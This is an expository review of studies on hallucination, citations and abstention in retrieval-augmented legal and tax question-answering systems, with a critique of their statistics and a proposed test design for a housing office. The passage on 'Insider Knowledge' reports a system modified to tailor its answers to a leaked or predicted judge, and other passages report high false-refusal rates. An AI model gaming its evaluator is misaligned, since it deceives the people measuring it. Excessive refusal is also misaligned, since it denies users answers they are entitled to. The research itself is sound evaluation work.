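*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment, found that reference links in AI search results raised trust by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. It used a representative sample of US adults, with 4,927 participants across all conditions. The questions concerned public issues such as inflation and gun control, and the effect was clear on only three of the nine topics, so it may differ for a personal legal question.

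The way a citation is presented may affect how well readers judge a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments with chatbots that analyse data, where citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. Claims about data differ from claims about law, but the housing office could try something similar by showing the quoted sentence from law-4 directly under the answer, so the tenant can compare the two without opening a link. Most tenants may still not look, so the office can't leave the support check to them.

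## What tests of complete systems show

A system that combines these rules at both gates should make fewer unsupported claims than one without them. Measuring the difference requires a baseline, and the most detailed baselines come from the legal field.

### Legal systems without gates

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight plain RAG systems on questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined lexical or embedding-based search with GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B. The model received ten passages and a standard prompt, and the systems did not check coverage before generation or citations before release.

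Most of the questions come from a benchmark that the same researchers describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote these questions and a legal expert checked them. An outside expert wrote another 142 by hand. The table shows, for four of the systems, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| System | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
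|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical search, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Embeddings, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Lexical search, Llama | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Embeddings, Llama | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

Lexical search with GPT-5 did best on the benchmark, hallucinating in 20.1% of its GDPR answers (tied with two other systems) and 8.33% of its civil-code answers. Llama still did poorly on the expert's questions, but lexical search with GPT-5 did not keep its lead, although Das and colleagues say that the rankings held up. On the expert's civil-code questions, the GPT-5 system did no better than embeddings with Llama, and embeddings with GPT-4 had about a quarter as many faulty answers.

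Hallucination rates are much higher per answer than per claim because each answer contains many claims. GPT-5's GDPR answers with lexical search contained 17.9 claims on average, and only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated. Half of the 30 faulty answers contained exactly one hallucinated claim. A pre-release gate that blocks the whole draft over any hallucinated claim would withhold a fifth of the answers, even though nearly all the claims in most of them were sound. A gate that can repair or remove a single sentence would lose far less.

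These figures also depend on a narrow definition of hallucination, which counts a claim only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. A true claim from the model's memory may therefore not be counted. For GPT-4 with lexical search, 2.9% of GDPR claims were hallucinated and another 4.7% were correct but absent from the passages. The "According to P" test would count both groups as unsupported, for a total of 7.6%.

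The automatic checker that produced the figures is unreliable too. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This should never exceed the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with lexical search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%, so the two evidently count different things. When Das and colleagues compared the checker with an expert's labels, it found only 1 of 7 contradictions among the GDPR claims and 8 of 24 among the civil-code claims. Only the ordinary rates are usable as a rough baseline for older models.

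### Commercial legal tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* reports an earlier and more careful measurement, from the spring of 2024. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, ran them on three commercial tools and graded every answer by hand. A second grader agreed with 85.4% of the labels in a sample of 48.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
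| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. "Hallucinated" means the answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of Das and colleagues. The questions were also deliberately hard.

A low answer rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 37% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination. The rate was probably low because the tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and so lacked material for many questions. That lack of material didn't make its remaining answers more accurate.

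In the study, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. A coverage check before generation might have caught some of these. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant and helpful, and only a check on the draft could have caught those.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed any that pointed to a case with a warning flag. If so, this rule made the error harder to spot, because it left the outdated claim in place but removed the citation that would have shown it was outdated. A rule that suppresses a citation should also withhold the claim that depends on it.

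These products have changed since, and a newer independent test of them is hard to find. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published results for three legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were not included.

### CiteGuard-RAG with and without validation

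The makers of the commercial tools disclose little about their rules, but Barua and colleagues describe in detail those of CiteGuard-RAG, their housing-law system. It refuses before generation if the passages are insufficient, though the paper gives no threshold for sufficiency. Otherwise, it passes up to four of the top eight passages to a small local model. A sentence with a valid citation then has to reach only one of the validator's two thresholds, 0.10 for word overlap or 0.40 for embedding similarity. A draft that fails gets one more try before release.

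The main test has 150 questions about 18 housing-law documents from several US states and cities. The documents contain the answers to 123 of the questions but not to the other 27. People wrote 100 of the questions, and a language model helped with the other 50. With all the rules on, the system wrongly refused 1.8% of the answerable questions and correctly refused 96.4% of the unanswerable ones. Barua and colleagues then switched off the validation.

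| | Validation on | Validation off |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Grounded answer accuracy | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Citation validity | 98.3% | 12.3% |
| Hallucination | 0.0% | 18.6% |

This looks like overwhelming evidence for a gate before release, but the comparison has serious problems.

The 0.0% hallucination rate is close to true by definition. The paper counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains an unsupported sentence, and the validator determines which sentences are unsupported. A system that releases only drafts that pass the validator will therefore score zero, however poor the validator is. The thresholds are also so low that the validator would accept the false 14-day deadline as supported. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.0% applies only under their definition and doesn't rule out legal or factual errors.

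The rise in hallucination, 18.6 percentage points, is also too small to explain the 89.6-point fall in grounded accuracy. Citation validity fell by 86 points, and an answer has to meet the citation requirements to count as grounded, so most of the lost accuracy probably comes from missing or malformed citations rather than wrong answers. For example, an answer that gave a tenant the right deadline without a source marker would count as a failure.

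The paper's regeneration rate makes even this hard to believe. With validation on, the system regenerated only 0.9% of its answers, so nearly all first drafts passed. The model ran at temperature 0, which should make it write almost the same drafts every time. Without the validator, the system should therefore have given nearly the same answers, with accuracy still close to 98%. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt that asks for citations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the validator's effect.

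The percentages don't match the stated numbers of questions either. Correctly refusing 26 of the 27 unanswerable questions would give a rate of 96.3%, not 96.4%. Neither 123 nor 150 questions can give an accuracy of 98.3%, a false-refusal rate of 1.8% or a regeneration rate of 0.9%. The figures for every configuration that Barua and colleagues rejected, such as those with other chunk sizes and embedding models, fit a set of 65 questions, but the chosen configuration's 99.1% retrieval accuracy cannot come from 65 questions. It seems that the chosen configuration was tested on a different set from the others, so its lead over them is doubtful as well.

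### Systems that know how they will be judged

Grading a system with its own validator is an extreme form of circular evaluation. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a milder form in *Insider Knowledge*. Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether an answer contains certain key facts, called nuggets, and some RAG systems now use nuggets to write their answers. Dietz and colleagues modified one such system to tailor its answers to the judge. It could reach nearly perfect scores when the judge's prompt or list of nuggets leaked, or when the system could predict them.

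A housing office could make this mistake unintentionally if it uses a groundedness filter to screen answers before release and then reports the filter's average score as a measure of quality. The average will be high because the filter has already removed the low-scoring answers. Any claim the filter wrongly accepts will also count as a success in the report.

Switching to a judge from another company would not necessarily help. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared how different models judged the same answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. Among answers that avoided the claim, a judge that was the same model as the writer flagged 4.3 percentage points fewer than the other judges did. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between its labels and the judges' task, not to leniency towards the model's own work. It matters more that the evaluation uses a different test from the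 gate, preferably by having people compare the answers with the documents.

### CiteGuard-RAG on privacy policies and contracts

Barua and colleagues also ran the complete system on two outside datasets. PrivacyQA contains questions about privacy policies, and experts have marked the relevant passages. In CUAD, the task is to find particular clauses in contracts. Barua and colleagues don't state how many of these questions are answerable, but their percentages fit only the counts below.

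| | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable and unanswerable questions | 166 and 34 | 25 and 25 |
| Retrieval recall | 93.4% | 100% |
| Citation validity | 100% | 100% |
| Evidence support | 81.3% | 36% |
| Answerable questions refused | 18.7% | 56% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 23.5% | 8% |
| Answer accuracy | 68.5% | 54% |

"Evidence support" in this table mostly measures how often the system answered, because a refusal has no claim to support. All citations on CUAD were valid, and the low evidence-support figure seems to come mainly from refusals. The system refused 14 of the 25 answerable questions, and 9 of its 11 answers had support. On PrivacyQA, it refused 31 of 166, and the evidence-support figure corresponds to exactly the remaining 135. The two unsupported CUAD answers are puzzling because the validator should have blocked them.

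The false refusals are the larger problem. On CUAD, the system refused more than half of the answerable questions even though the search found the relevant text every time. Barua and colleagues explain that finding a contract clause differs from answering an ordinary question, and the relevant text is often scattered. But the false-refusal rate also rose tenfold on PrivacyQA, which is much closer to the task they designed the system for. An office that used these rules and thresholds should expect to adjust them to its own documents.

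The 54% accuracy on CUAD makes the system look better than it is, since a program that refused every question would have scored 50%. The figure must cover all 50 questions, because 54% of 25 isn't a whole number, and so it represents 27 successes. If those include the 23 correct refusals, the system correctly answered only 4 of the 25 answerable questions.

Barua and colleagues did not run the system without validation on either dataset, so these results show how the complete system behaves on new material, but not whether the validator made it better or worse there.

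### A tax system with one author and 55 questions

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) tested a similar combination of rules on US tax guidance. The collection has 298 documents from the federal, California and New York tax authorities, split into 10,491 passages. Before generation, the system abstains if the best passage's similarity to the question is below a threshold. Before release, it checks that every paragraph has a citation in the right format. If a draft fails, the model tries again, and after several failures the system abstains. The test used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

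This citation rule is weaker than the housing office's. One citation can cover a whole paragraph, and the software checks only its presence and format, without comparing the cited passage with the text.

On 55 handwritten questions, human evaluation gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The cited text fully supports the claim | 94.5% |
| Citations have the right format | 100% |
| The system abstained correctly when information was missing | 88.0% |
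| Claims without evidence | 1.8% |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 |

Shanivendra concludes that the design substantially reduces unsupported claims, but he never ran a baseline, so his evidence can't show a reduction. His comparisons with ordinary RAG and with a design that searches model-written summaries are only descriptive. The same small model might have done almost as well on these questions without any rules.

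The 1.8% presumably means 1 question in 55. With a sample that small, the true rate could be close to 10%. The denominators are also unclear. The support figure fits 52 of 55, which suggests that the system answered every question, but an abstention accuracy of 88.0% requires at least 25 cases. Either the support figure counts abstentions as successes or the percentages refer to different units. The paper doesn't report how many questions the system declined, so readers can't tell whether it kept its error rate low by answering only the easy ones.

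The human ratings are similarly hard to assess. The paper refers to both "a human reviewer" and "reviewers", without saying how many there were, whether Shanivendra was among them or how often they agreed. As the sole author, Shanivendra probably also wrote the questions, chose the threshold and built the system. The results justify a proper trial, but they are too weak to estimate how much forced citation or abstention contributes.

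### When better search makes good answers look wrong

An evaluation with a baseline and enough questions can still mislead if it mislabels which questions the system should have declined. The section on coverage checks described a shortcut that can cause such errors by labeling a search result insufficient if it contains none of the passages marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov showed in October 2026 that this shortcut is especially damaging when a test compares complete systems with different search methods.

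The test ran 858 questions from conversations in the RECOR benchmark through four search methods of increasing quality, keeping the top five passages each time. A language model, phi-4, then read each set of passages together with a reference answer and judged whether the passages supported it. The table shows phi-4's judgments of the results that the shortcut had labelled insufficient. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

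| Results without a marked passage | Weakest search | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 614 | 158 |
| Contained the answer | 173 | 114 |
| Contained part of it | 66 | 31 |
| Did not contain it | 375 | 13 |

Excluding partial cases, the shortcut was right about 68% of the results from the weakest search and 10% of those from the strongest. If a system used the strongest search and answered all 114 questions in the second row correctly, the shortcut would record all 114 as false answers. A system that refused all 158 questions would get a perfect abstention score while withholding 114 answers it had found.

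Part of this decline occurs because good search leaves few results that really are insufficient, so even a modest number of labelling errors can outnumber them.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested in several ways whether phi-4 too readily labelled passages sufficient when they were on the right subject. When they paired questions with passages from other conversations, phi-4 labelled only 4.1% of them sufficient. They also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the disputed results of three of the search methods. It was right 62–67% of the time, compared with 23–30% when phi-4 had labelled the passages insufficient and 1% with no passages. Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled 250 results without being shown which search had produced them. By its labels, the shortcut's precision fell from 70% to 21%, a smaller drop but still a large one. The judges often disagreed about individual cases, so the trend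 is more certain than the exact figures.

Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons that a study might report, such as whether one model refuses more than another. With the strongest search, the shortcut made all three tested models appear to refuse less often after a failed search than when they had the right passages. On MTRAG, the shortcut's precision fell from 72% to 50%.

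If the housing office improved its search but kept its old labels, its abstention scores would probably get worse even as its answers got better. It could avoid some relabelling by using questions that the collection certainly cannot answer.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant for scientific papers and tests it with two kinds of such questions. Some ask about papers that don't exist. Any document identifier in the reply that isn't in the collection is a fabricated citation, which ordinary software can count without a judge. Other questions ask about 49 real papers, once with the normal collection and once with a copy from which the researchers removed those papers. Before each run, software confirms that the papers are in the normal collection and not in the copy. This check matters because the researchers at first overlooked a second index that still contained the text. They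 also disable web access so the system can't find the missing papers online.

For the deposit question, the office would have to remove the law and every leaflet that repeats the 30-day deadline. If it missed one, the test would count a correct answer as false.

### Switching one rule at a time

A test can isolate what each rule contributes by keeping the questions, retriever and model the same and switching one rule at a time. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) does something similar for search methods and language models, running every combination on the same questions and scoring retrieval, correctness and support separately. No published study seems to have done this for coverage checks, forced citation and refusal rules together.

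Two studies come close to isolating the effect of a single rule. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks claims in scientific papers, includes a test that changes only how the system applies its decision rules and holds the claims, the evidence and the judgments of sufficiency fixed. This change alone affected how reliable the verdicts were. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested models without retrieved passages, using the same questions with and without an instruction not to guess if they were uncertain of a legal citation. This produced 19,596 paired replies per model. With the instruction, Qwen3-14B's rate of misleading answers fell from 89.8% to 69.9%. The drop came entirely from refusals, as the model abstained on 30.1% of questions and its correct citations stayed near zero. A test that reported only the misleading answers would have hidden this.

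The housing office could run a full test of four rules: the instruction to abstain, the coverage check, the request for citations and the citation check. It would first save the retrieved passages for every question so that all configurations use the same ones. The instruction to abstain and the request for citations change what the model writes, so the office would need four sets of drafts, one for each combination of the two.

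Testing the coverage check and the citation check requires no further drafts if they only block answers. The policy engine can record what each would have decided while the orchestrator enforces neither. The office can then work out which answers each combination would have released, so four runs cover all 16 combinations. This also avoids the problem with the CiteGuard-RAG comparison, because the same drafts are used with and without the validator. If a rule narrows the question or asks for another draft, as the office's own policy does, that version needs an extra run.

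Testing all the combinations matters because the rules overlap. Suppose the plain system makes 100 unsupported claims. The coverage check alone would prevent 60 of them, the citation check alone would prevent 80, and both together would prevent 90. Removing the coverage check from the complete system would then let through only 10 more claims, not 60. An office deciding whether to keep the coverage check needs the smaller figure, since the citation check will be there anyway.

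If the office leaves the citation check on but doesn't ask the model for citations, the check will block nearly every draft for missing citation markers, however well the retrieved passages support it. To compare support fairly, the judges should read every draft against all the retrieved passages, whether or not it has citations.

Staff would count unsupported statements and answered parts without knowing which rules produced each answer, as in a test of the citation instruction alone. They should not see the validator's scores either. They would also count factual errors and use only the passages to judge whether the system should have answered each part. Two people should grade some of the same answers to show how closely their judgments agree.

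It also helps to record where each failure arose. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a third of one commercial product's failures were cases where it abstained even though the retrieved text contained the answer. An overall score would not have revealed this problem, and better search could not have fixed it.

The office would need a few hundred questions to test a rule. Suppose the rule cut the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 10% to 5%. If the configurations with and without the rule were given different questions, the test would need about 430 questions per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If both were given the same questions, about 220 would be enough, provided the rule removed unsupported claims from 6% of answers and introduced them in 1%. The office should choose its thresholds beforehand, using a separate set of questions.
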